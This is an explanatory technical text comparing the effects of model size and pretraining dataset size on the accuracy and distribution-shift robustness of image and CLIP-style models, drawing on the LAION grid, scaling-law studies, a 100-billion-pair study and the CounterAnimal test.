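Many newer image networks use self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. A prominent recent family is *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025). Its main network has 6.7 billion parameters, and the family also includes ViTs from Small up to ViT-H+, an enlarged Huge version with 840 million parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, reports that DINOv3's pretraining set has 1.689 billion images, selected from public Instagram posts. Because the family has many model sizes and a single collection of images,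 it looks well suited to testing the effect of model size.

The smaller networks learned by *distillation*, as the small Perception Encoder did. Each was trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, the 6.7-billion-parameter network. ViT-H+ comes close to its teacher on a range of tasks with about an eighth of the parameters, but it might have done much worse without the large network to learn from, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

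DINOv2, the preceding generation, has the same problem. Its smaller versions learned from a network with 1.1 billion parameters, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Studies that download several sizes of DINOv3 also have this problem. For example, all four DINOv3 networks in *UltraBench 2*, which have 86 to 307 million parameters, are distilled.

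The DINOv3 results therefore neither confirm nor revise the interaction seen in the supervised ResNets and ViTs. Testing it properly would require training each model size from scratch, without a teacher, on nested subsets of the same 1.689 billion images. Distillation is still useful for deployment, because a developer can pretrain a model with billions of parameters once and then run a much smaller network that keeps most of the benefit.

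## Image-text pretraining at web scale

JFT-300M, the largest supervised pretraining set in the ResNet and ViT comparisons, has about 300 million images, and researchers fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet before testing them. Image-text collections hold billions of pairs, and zero-shot classification lets researchers test a model directly after pretraining, so unequal fine-tuning can't make one network look better than another.

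Researchers usually enlarge the text encoder along with the image encoder, so the parameter counts in this section cover both unless stated otherwise. For models tested zero-shot, ImageNet accuracy is a common reference point but not strictly ID accuracy.

At web scale, the number of samples seen during training becomes a third factor alongside dataset size and model size. A training run of 3 billion samples goes through a collection of 2.3 billion pairs little more than once, so enlarging the collection further can hardly help unless training also gets longer. An experiment on dataset size or model size therefore has to hold the number of samples seen fixed.

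### The LAION grid

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), ran the main open grid of model and dataset sizes. They trained CLIP models with three image encoders (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) on LAION-80M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B (80 million, 407 million and 2.32 billion image-text pairs). They trained each combination separately for 3, 13 and 34 billion samples, adapting the learning-rate schedule to each length. They trained two larger encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, only on LAION-2B. The 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU-hours, more than a fifth of them for ViT-H/14.

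The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on five shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Network | Parameters | Samples seen | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 3 billion | 38.0% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 13 billion | 42.2% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 34 billion | 43.0% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
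| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 3 billion | 43.5% | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 13 billion | 47.3% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 34 billion | 49.3% | 57.1% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 3 billion | 48.3% | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 13 billion | 52.2% | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 34 billion | 54.2% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 34 billion | – | – | 71.1% |
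| ViT-g/14 | 1.37 billion | 13 billion | – | – | 69.6% |

The three datasets are nearly nested subsets of one source. LAION-80M is part of LAION-400M. LAION-400M is not part of LAION-2B, but LAION gathered both with the same procedure. To compare the two at equal size, Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B. It scored 63.6% on ImageNet, against 63.4% for the same architecture trained on LAION-400M. They tested only one architecture, and only on ImageNet, so a small difference on the shifted sets remains possible.

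Memorised test images are unlikely to explain the results. About 4% of ImageNet-R images and 5% of ImageNet-Sketch images seemed to have a duplicate in LAION-400M. Removing these images changed ViT-H/14's accuracy by 0.1 points on ImageNet-R and less on ImageNet-Sketch.

### Why a compute axis hides the two factors

Cherti and colleagues summarise the grid with power laws of the form

*E* = β · *C<sup>α</sup>*,

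where *E* is the error rate as a fraction and *C* is the total training compute. They calculate *C* by multiplying the operations needed for one image-caption pair, in billions, by the samples seen. They then sort the runs into bins by compute and fit the law to the best run in each bin. For comparison, they fit the same formula to three of OpenAI's CLIP models.

| Pretraining data | Error on ImageNet | Error on the five shifted sets |
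|---|---|---|
| LAION | 5.86 · *C*<sup>−0.11</sup> | 11.61 · *C*<sup>−0.13</sup> |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 23.18 · *C*<sup>−0.16</sup> | 211.66 · *C*<sup>−0.24</sup> |

For models pretrained on LAION data, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the errors on ImageNet and 9% of those on the shifted sets. These rates are similar, and Cherti and colleagues conclude that gains on ImageNet from scaling bring corresponding gains in robustness.

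These laws can't separate data from parameters. The formula for *C* contains the samples seen but not the number of distinct pairs, so replacing LAION-80M with LAION-2B leaves *C* unchanged. It also treats a more expensive network and a longer run as interchangeable. The grid happens to include three ways of spending almost the same compute, about 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> in these units:

| Network and samples seen | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
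|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 34 billion | 43.0% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| ViT-B/16, 13 billion | 47.3% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 3 billion | 48.3% | 57.5% | 57.6% |

All nine runs would appear at nearly the same point on the compute axis, but their accuracy ranges from 43% to 58%. The fitted line passes near the most accurate run and gives no information about the others.

The LAION and OpenAI exponents are also hard to compare directly. OpenAI's three networks all trained on the same 400 million pairs for the same number of samples, so only the network changes along that line, whereas the runs behind the LAION line also differ in dataset and training length. A fairer comparison uses only the three networks that trained on LAION-400M for 13 billion samples. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, their results imply an exponent of about −0.13 on ImageNet and −0.14 on the shifted sets. This removes much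 of the difference from OpenAI's −0.16 on ImageNet, but most of the difference on the shifted sets remains. Cherti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's images are closer to ImageNet.

### What more pairs and more parameters each add

The six runs of 34 billion samples with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 allow the cleanest comparisons because they all used the same peak learning rate and nearly the same batch size, between 86,000 and 90,000 pairs. The next table, calculated from the published results, gives the gain in average accuracy on the shifted sets when one factor changes.

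| Change, at 34 billion samples seen | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 407 million pairs, ViT-B/16 | 7.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 80 to 407 million pairs, ViT-L/14 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 407 million to 2.32 billion pairs, ViT-B/16 | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 407 million to 2.32 billion pairs, ViT-L/14 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, LAION-80M | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |
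| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 8.9 points | 5.9 points |

Up to about 400 million pairs, doubling the data and doubling the parameters raise accuracy by similar amounts. Beyond that, doubling the parameters adds about six times as much accuracy as doubling the data. The supervised ResNets followed the same pattern on ObjectNet, where data had the larger effect up to ImageNet-21k and parameters did from there to JFT-300M.

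Adding parameters also has diminishing returns. Going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B adds 3.6 points, or 3.0 per doubling of parameters. Going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-g/14 at 13 billion samples also adds 3.0 points per doubling. Both larger models had half the peak learning rate of ViT-L/14, so these figures are less certain.

Dataset size and model size also reinforce each other. From LAION-80M to LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 gains 13.3 points and ViT-B/16 gains 9.4, an interaction of 4 points. The larger network also gains more in logits and in the share of errors removed, which is 29% compared with 18% for the smaller network. Most of the interaction comes from the step between 80 and 407 million pairs, where the larger network gains 3.2 points more. From LAION-400M to LAION-2B it gains only 0.8 points more, which could easily be chance, since two identical ViT-B/32 runs differed by 0.4 points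 on ImageNet.

As in the supervised grids, the gain attributed to "parameters" includes the effect of extra computation per image. ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches than ViT-B/32 and needs 2.8 times the computation. When trained on LAION-2B, it is 6.1 points more accurate on the shifted sets, or 4.2 points per doubling of computation. ViT-L/14 needs 4.3 times the computation of ViT-B/16 and gains 4.3 points per doubling, so with LAION-2B, enlarging the network helps about as much as using the same computation for smaller patches. With LAION-80M, smaller patches still add 4.3 points per doubling, but the larger network adds only 2.4. Extra parameters need a large dataset to give their full benefit, while smaller patches help about equally with all three datasets.

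An average over five tests can also give one of them too much influence. These are the results for networks trained on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B:

| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.2% | 62.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.5% | 80.6% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53.7% | 56.1% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| ObjectNet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.5% | 69.7% |
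| ImageNet-A | 25.4% | 38.2% | 53.9% | 59.2% |

ImageNet-A accounts for more than a third of the average gain from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14. On the other four datasets, the larger network gains 5 to 10 points.

*An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) provides a partial check using CLIPA, a different training method that uses less compute. Replacing a ViT-L/16 with a ViT-H/14 raised ImageNet accuracy from 69.3% to 72.8%. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added 1.3 points, and training five times longer, to about 13 billion samples, brought accuracy to 77.9%. Enlarging the network again added more than enlarging the dataset. But the changes were made one after another, so the size of each gain depends on the order of the changes. The figures are also for ImageNet itself, not for shifted images.

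### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a factor so limited that increasing the others hardly helps. The LAION grid has examples for all three factors.

Training ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M improved accuracy on the shifted sets only in the longer runs. LAION-2B had no advantage at 3 billion training samples, but it led by 0.8 points at 13 billion and 2.3 points at 34 billion. In the shortest run, the network sees each LAION-400M pair only about seven times, so it has not yet learned all it can from the smaller set. A researcher who tested only short runs would wrongly conclude that adding data beyond 400 million pairs doesn't help.

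Cherti and colleagues report that accuracy was lower with the larger dataset in some of the shorter runs. For example, ViT-B/32 trained on 13 billion samples reached 63.2% ImageNet accuracy with LAION-400M and 62.5% with LAION-2B. But the LAION-400M run used a batch size of 86,016 and the LAION-2B run used 32,768. In their control experiment, that difference in batch size changed accuracy by about half a point, so it may explain most of the gap.

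Dataset size was the bottleneck for networks trained on LAION-80M. ViT-L/14 reached 54.2% on the shifted sets after 34 billion samples, or about 425 passes over the data. With LAION-400M, the same network reached 57.5% after only 3 billion samples. Cherti and colleagues also describe ViT-L/14 as limited by data on LAION-400M, because its accuracy at finding the right image for a caption barely changed between 13 and 34 billion samples. Its accuracy on the shifted images still rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 on LAION-2B, so the limit was less strict on these images.

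Longer training never reduced average accuracy on the shifted sets in this grid, and 34 billion samples was the best tested length for every combination. Comparing datasets at equal samples seen therefore gives the same result here as comparing each at its own best length. By contrast, the ResNet-101x3 of Djolonga and colleagues got worse after a few hundred passes over a small subset.

Model size was the limiting factor for ViT-B/32, whose best result was 52.5%, with all of LAION-2B and 34 billion samples. ViT-L/14 came within half a point of this with LAION-80M and 13 billion samples. It used 1/29 as many distinct image-text pairs but about 4.5 times the compute. With LAION-400M and 3 billion samples, ViT-L/14 also came within about a point of the best ViT-B/16 result, this time with less than half the compute.

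Collecting more than a few hundred million pairs is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile with a small training budget. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024), which studies data, architecture and training strategy at limited budgets, reports that the best architecture and training method depend on the compute available. Results from small runs may therefore not hold for large ones. The paper also reports that data quality matters as well as quantity, and that augmentation can improve CLIP without much extra computation.

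### Rising accuracy with little change in effective robustness

Radford and colleagues compared OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts. All of the CLIP models, which included small and large ResNets and ViTs, had much higher effective robustness, and they reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images by up to 75%. All of them were trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so the comparison can't show whether the number of pairs mattered.

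Results for other pretraining sets suggest that the advantage doesn't require an enormous number of pairs. Crabbé and colleagues found that, for each architecture, the most robust models were zero-shot CLIP models trained on any of six web collections, ranging from CC-12M, with about 12 million pairs, to LAION-2B. CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with their original captions, were not robust. The advantage seems to be limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did not outperform standard models in tests of anything other than natural shifts.

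In the LAION grid, increasing model or dataset size raises accuracy substantially but changes effective robustness little. A straight line relating the logit of ImageNet accuracy to the logit of average accuracy on the shifted sets fits all 29 runs with an R² of 0.99, and every run lies within about 2 points of it. At 34 billion samples, going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raises accuracy on the shifted sets by 11 to 15 points but moves a model up by only 1 to 3 points relative to the line. Going from LAION-80M to LAION-2B raises accuracy by 9 to 13 points and moves a model down by 1 to 3 points relative to the line.

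This line is fitted to the CLIP runs, so it lies well above the line for ImageNet models. All the LAION models share most of the advantage that Radford and colleagues found. Adding image-text pairs or parameters moves a model along the higher line, improving both ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under domain shift. Differences of 1 to 3 points should be treated with caution, because the average includes ImageNet-A, on which accuracy doesn't follow a straight line.

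### Scaling laws with little repetition

Heavy repetition is a weakness of the LAION grid. Even on LAION-2B, a run of 34 billion samples shows each pair about 15 times. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, argue that this repetition distorts extrapolations to larger scales. They used 15 network configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples. Their datasets had 1.4 billion pairs each, so even the longest runs made fewer than three passes over the data. They also tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run.

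They fitted a more flexible law,

*L*(*C*) = *A* · (*C* + *B*)<sup>−*α*</sup> + *e*,

where *L* is the error rate. The constant *B* lets error level off at very small compute, where a model is close to guessing, and *e* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The law predicted 79.6% ImageNet accuracy for a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples from the DataComp collection, and the actual model had reached 79.2%.

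The study compares CLIP with MaMMUT, which also learns to generate captions. CLIP was more accurate at small compute, but MaMMUT overtook it on ImageNet between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> GFLOPs (billions of operations) with every dataset tested. In tests with DataComp, MaMMUT also had higher average accuracy on the five shifted sets at large compute. The benefit of scale therefore depends on the training objective as well as on data and parameters.

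The benefit also depends on the dataset. Nezhurina and colleagues trained on DataComp-1.4B, Re-LAION-1.4B (a safety-checked version of LAION-2B) and DFN-1.4B. At the same number of pairs, ImageNet error fell fastest with DFN and slowest with Re-LAION. The DFN runs stopped at about 300 million samples, so that result is less certain at large scale. A filter model fine-tuned on ImageNet also selected DFN's pairs, which could give DFN an advantage on this test.

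When few pairs repeat, the effect of the number of distinct pairs is harder to separate from the effect of training length. Until a run has gone through all 1.4 billion pairs, nearly every additional sample is a new pair, so both quantities grow together. The error curves therefore measure their joint effect, whereas the LAION grid can vary one while holding the other fixed.

The study shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and samples seen. Training a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion samples takes about 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> GFLOPs. For the same compute, the fitted laws favour a smaller network with 279 million parameters, trained on about 23 billion samples. But the predicted ImageNet accuracies are nearly equal, at 79.4% for the smaller network and 79.6% for the larger. A developer who expects many users could choose the smaller network because it costs less to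 run.

That choice assumes a supply of 23 billion different pairs, many more than these open collections have. Repeating pairs may lower accuracy. The MaMMUT ViT-L/14 that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 12.8 billion samples reached 80.3% on ImageNet, while their law had predicted 82.0%. They attribute the gap to repeating each pair about nine times. The CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp had as much repetition but fell only 0.4 points short of its predicted accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

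### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google tested a far larger range of dataset sizes in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of 1 and 10 billion. They trained ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 models on each set for up to 100 billion samples, which is 100 passes over the smallest set and one over the largest. They used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different loss function. Nezhurina and colleagues found that SigLIP and CLIP scale very similarly on ImageNet.

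The experiment is close to ideal for measuring the effect of dataset size because it uses random subsets of one source, several model sizes and the same number of samples seen during training. But it didn't include the five shifted ImageNet sets. The table shows accuracy after 100 billion samples seen, on ImageNet and on two tasks using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world.

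| Test | Network | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | ViT-B/16 | 58.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | ViT-L/16 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | ViT-H/14 | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street objects, zero-shot | ViT-B/16 | 48.0% | 48.1% | 48.4% |
| Dollar Street objects, zero-shot | ViT-L/16 | 49.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
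| Dollar Street objects, zero-shot | ViT-H/14 | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Dollar Street location, 10 examples per class | ViT-B/16 | 22.3% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Dollar Street location, 10 examples per class | ViT-L/16 | 36.4% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Dollar Street location, 10 examples per class | ViT-H/14 | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

Increasing the pretraining set from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs adds at most 1.2 points on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference for ViT-H/14 across all their standard tests, which also include finding the right caption for an image (*p* = 0.9). The improvement on six tests of cultural diversity was significant (*p* = 0.002). They suggest the 100-billion-pair set contains enough examples of rare cultural concepts for a model to learn them.

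Increasing the pretraining data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs helps most with guessing where a photograph was taken, adding 4 to 6 points on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street object test is closer to domain shift, because models must recognise ImageNet classes in photographs from homes in many countries. On that test, the effect of the extra pairs ranges from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.2.

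On ImageNet, enlarging the network improves accuracy far more than adding data does. ViT-L/16 has the same patch size as ViT-B/16 but about 3.6 times as many parameters in its image encoder, and it is 10 to 11 points more accurate at every dataset size. Training on a hundred times as many pairs adds only 2 points for ViT-B/16 and 5 for ViT-H/14. On the Dollar Street objects, neither a larger network nor more data improves accuracy much. With 100 billion pairs, ViT-L/16 is less than 3 points ahead of ViT-B/16.

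More pretraining data also leaves a large accuracy gap between objects from rich and poor homes. With 1 billion pairs, ViT-H/14 recognised 32.3% of the objects from homes in the lowest income group and 64.5% of those in the highest. With 100 billion pairs, it recognised 34.1% and 66.1%, so the gap was still 32 points.

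## Estimating the two effects from published models

Few research groups can afford to train a model for every combination of model size and pretraining dataset size. Testing published models costs far less, and hundreds are publicly available. Researchers can look for *matched pairs* of models that differ in only one factor, or fit a regression to many models at once.

### Matched pairs

Two models are best matched when the same team trained both with one recipe. OpenAI trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the same data and for the same number of samples, so they are a good pair for estimating the effect of model size, although the larger network also needs more computation per image.

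Pairs of models that differ only in dataset size are harder to find, since a team that gathers more images usually changes the kind of images too. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k with another trained on about 780 times as many images. Across four shifted test sets, the first averages 50.4% accuracy and the second 74%, a gain of about 2.5 points per doubling of the data. But the second network learned partly from images without human labels, so the number of images isn't the only difference.

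Other results in the same paper show how misleading such a pair can be. A ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1k averages 50.5% accuracy on 100-class versions of the shifted tests. The same network averages 65.5% after training on about 1.2 million images from JANuS, a collection that Feuer and colleagues built from four sources to cover just those 100 classes. Trained on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k together, about ten times as many images, it averages 53.8%. Comparing only the last two results would suggest that ten times as much data lowers accuracy by about 12 points.

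Before trusting a comparison between two models, a researcher should list the image source, labels, samples seen, patch size, resolution and batch size of both. Finding pairs of models from several teams also helps. If the estimated effect of doubling the data varies widely across pairs, some unlisted difference is probably affecting the results.

### Why regression is fragile here

The simplest regression is the formula for gains per doubling without its interaction term:

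accuracy = *c* + *p* · *n* + *q* · *d*,

where *n* and *d* count doublings of parameters and data, and *p* and *q* are the gains per doubling. A factorial grid keeps *n* and *d* uncorrelated, but in published models they rise together. If their correlation is *r*, the standard errors of *p* and *q* are

1/√(1 − *r*²)

times what they would be without the correlation. At *r* = 0.95 this factor is 3.2, so an estimate of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 becomes one with a standard error of 1.6.

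Adding more models shrinks the standard errors but doesn't remove the bias from differing recipes. Suppose a newer training recipe adds *g* points and, among models with equal data, the share using it rises by *k* with each doubling of parameters. A regression that leaves out the recipe will then estimate the benefit of doubling the parameters as *p* + *g* · *k* instead of *p*. If the recipe adds 6 points and *k* is 25 percentage points, the estimate is 1.5 points too high.

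Models from one team also share code, data and tuning habits, so they tend to lie on the same side of the regression line. If each team contributes *m* models whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, a total of *M* models carries about as much information as

*M* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent ones. This applies to factors that don't vary within a team, as is often true of dataset size. With 100 models from ten teams and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only about 18.

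Several checks can expose these problems. The researcher should report the correlation between *n* and *d*, then refit the regression with each team left out in turn. A coefficient that changes sign when one team is missing depends on that team's recipe. Giving every team its own constant makes the regression compare models only within teams. If *p* then falls sharply, much of the apparent effect of size came from differences between teams. Adding computation per image and samples seen as variables shows whether the regression had attributed their effects to parameter count. Finally, the regression should predict the differences within a controlled grid that it wasn't fitted to.

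### A meta-analysis of 650 models

Feuer and colleagues tested more than 650 models, mostly from public libraries, on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. To compare sizes, they sorted the models into three groups by parameter count instead of fitting a regression. They averaged only the ten best models in each group so that old models wouldn't lower the averages. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose steadily with size. The larger groups also contained far more than their share of the 100 best models.

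| Parameters | Models tested | Among the 100 best | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 438 | 13 | 3% |
| 50 to 100 million | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| Over 100 million | 86 | 54 | 63% |

Averaging the ten best models in each group favours the small models, because their ten are chosen from 438 and the large models' ten from only 86. If accuracy had the same normal distribution in both groups, the top ten small models would average about 0.7 standard deviations higher. The large models' advantage therefore does not come from averaging the top ten.

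It could still come from other differences between the groups. Large models are more likely to have a modern architecture and a large pretraining set, and architecture alone can matter a lot. VGG-16, an old convolutional network, and VOLO-D5, a recent transformer, were both trained on 1.2 million images but average 26.6% and 59.4% on the shifted sets.

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that a study of published models can't control carefully for such differences, so they also trained more than 25 models on JANuS. Larger ResNets usually did better in these experiments too, but gained little when data was scarce. With 120,000 images or fewer, a larger network could do worse than a smaller one. This agrees with the interaction in the supervised grids, which the meta-analysis couldn't have shown with its three size groups.

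The two approaches also led to opposite conclusions about whether ViTs or convolutional networks do better. Of the 100 best published models, 60 were ViTs, although the study included fewer ViTs (204) than convolutional networks (385). In the controlled runs, a small ViT did worse than a ResNet-50 of similar size at every amount of data, by 17 points with 120,000 images and by 13 with about 2.4 million. Feuer and colleagues attribute the success of the published ViTs partly to newer variants and training strategies. Such differences could also inflate the estimated effect of model size, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence of how much size contributes.

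### The CounterAnimal claim

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) concluded from published models that larger CLIP models are less misled by backgrounds, while more pretraining data alone brings no such improvement. (They are a different group from the Google researchers who pretrained on 100 billion pairs.)

Wang and colleagues' test set, CounterAnimal, has photographs of 45 animal classes from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They labelled the background of each photograph and measured how well a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M recognised each animal on each background. They kept the classes where its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background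 in the "hard" group, which gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs in total. The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

The published results include a comparison of two model sizes, each pretrained on datasets of two sizes. All scores are zero-shot, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers.

| Network | Pretraining set | Easy | Hard | Drop |
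|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |

Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raises accuracy on the hard photographs by 1.0 point for ViT-B/16 and 3.0 for ViT-L/14. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raises it by 11.1 points with LAION-400M and 13.1 with LAION-2B. The data doubled 2.5 times and the parameters 1.5 times, so each doubling of the data adds about 0.4 to 1.2 points and each doubling of the parameters adds about 7 to 9. Beyond 400 million pairs, the LAION grid showed a similar imbalance on the ImageNet shifts.

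The drop between the two groups changes less. More data reduces it by 0.9 and 1.6 points, and the larger network reduces it by 3.4 and 4.0. The claim that data doesn't help is therefore too strong even on these figures.

Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M and ViT-B/32 out of their scaling comparison because they had used both to select the photographs, so they didn't base their conclusion about data on this LAION pair. That was reasonable, but the remaining pretraining sets come from different sources, so comparing them can't show the effect of the number of pairs. With ViT-B/16, switching from OpenAI's 400 million pairs to LAION-2B appears to lower hard accuracy by 3.4 points, while switching to the filtered DFN-2B set raises it by 14.0. These comparisons suggest that filtering can matter a lot, since the ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scores 70.6% on the hard photographs, ahead of the much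 larger ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

### Samples seen and computation per image

The LAION pair has its own confounder, training length. According to their labels in OpenCLIP, the library that supplied them, the LAION-400M models trained for 31 passes over the data ("E31"), or about 12.6 billion samples, while the LAION-2B models trained on 34 billion ("S34B") or 32 billion ("S32B").

Some of the small gain from LAION-2B therefore probably comes from longer training. In the LAION grid, going from LAION-400M with 13 billion samples to LAION-2B with 34 billion added 3.8 points on the ImageNet shifts for each of these networks. Changing only the dataset while keeping 13 billion samples added about 1 point. CounterAnimal results for a larger network, ViT-G/14, also suggest that training length matters. Trained on LAION-2B, it had a hard accuracy of 68.5% after 12 billion samples and 73.3% after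 34 billion, although the batch size also roughly doubled.

The 1.0-point gain for ViT-B/16 could also be due to chance, because two ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-2B for similar lengths of time differ by 1.5 points on the hard photographs.

These results support the conclusion that extra data adds little, but only once a dataset has 400 million pairs. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B scored 44.1% on the hard photographs, with a drop of 21.7 points, while one trained on the full set scored 64.2%, with a drop of 16.1 points. The second model also processed about ten times as many samples during training, so the gain isn't due to dataset size alone. Still, the LAION pair doesn't show that more data never helps on this test.

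The effect of model size has a different confounder, computation per image. ViT-B/16 has almost the same number of parameters as ViT-B/32, but it uses smaller patches, which require more computation per image. With OpenAI's data, the drop is 23.5 points for ViT-B/32 and 16.5 for ViT-B/16. Going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 nearly triples the parameters but reduces the drop only to 15.1 points, a fifth of the reduction between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16.

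Hard accuracy follows a similar pattern. With OpenAI's data, ViT-B/16 scores 10.9 points higher than ViT-B/32 using 2.8 times the computation, and ViT-L/14 scores another 13.7 points higher using 4.3 times as much again. These gains amount to 7.4 and 6.5 points per doubling of computation. With LAION-2B, the gains per doubling are 3.0 and 6.2 points, so parameters seem to contribute something extra there. Raising the image resolution of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels, which adds hardly any parameters, adds another 2.9 points and cuts the drop to 13.2. The safest description of the size effect is that larger networks that use more computation do better.

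### Accuracy on hard photographs and reliance on backgrounds

The drop is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds when models differ in overall accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp-1B has a smaller drop (14.3 points) than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but it recognises only 11.7% of the hard photographs, compared with 70.3% for the ViT-L/14.

Wang and colleagues report that effective robustness supports their conclusions, but the result is different for the four LAION models above when the baseline is a logit line fitted to the study's 15 ImageNet models (R² = 0.99). More data raises effective robustness by just under a point, and the larger network lowers it by about a point. These differences are too small to show that more data is better than a larger network, but they provide no evidence that the larger network is more robust to backgrounds than its higher accuracy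 predicts.

The same four models can also be compared using other scoring methods that Wang and colleagues published. One averages over 80 phrasings of each class name instead of using a single sentence. Another gives equal weight to each photograph instead of each class. CounterAnimal-I is a variant of the test that uses different backgrounds for some animals. The table gives changes in percentage points.

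| Measure and scoring | More data, ViT-B/16 | More data, ViT-L/14 | Larger network, LAION-400M | Larger network, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard accuracy, main scoring | +1.0 | +3.0 | +11.1 | +13.1 |
| Hard accuracy, 80 phrasings | 0.0 | +4.1 | +7.1 | +11.3 |
| Hard accuracy, photographs equal | +2.7 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +11.1 |
| Hard accuracy, CounterAnimal-I | −1.1 | +2.3 | +7.6 | +11.0 |
| Drop, main scoring | −0.9 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −4.0 |
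| Drop, 80 phrasings | −2.1 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Drop, photographs equal | −3.4 | +1.8 | −7.7 | −2.6 |
| Drop, CounterAnimal-I | −4.0 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −0.8 |

The larger network improves accuracy on the hard photographs far more than extra data does under every scoring method. Results for the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs vary much more. With 80 phrasings, data and size reduce the drop equally. On CounterAnimal-I, more data reduces the drop of ViT-B/16 by 4 points, but only because accuracy falls by 5 points on the easy photographs and by 1 point on the hard ones.

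Results for individual classes show the same contrast. With LAION-400M, the larger network has a smaller drop in 26 classes and a larger drop in the other 19. If we treat the 45 classes as a random sample, the average reduction of 3.3 points in the drop has a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be chance. The gain of 11.1 points in hard accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 and is clearly real.

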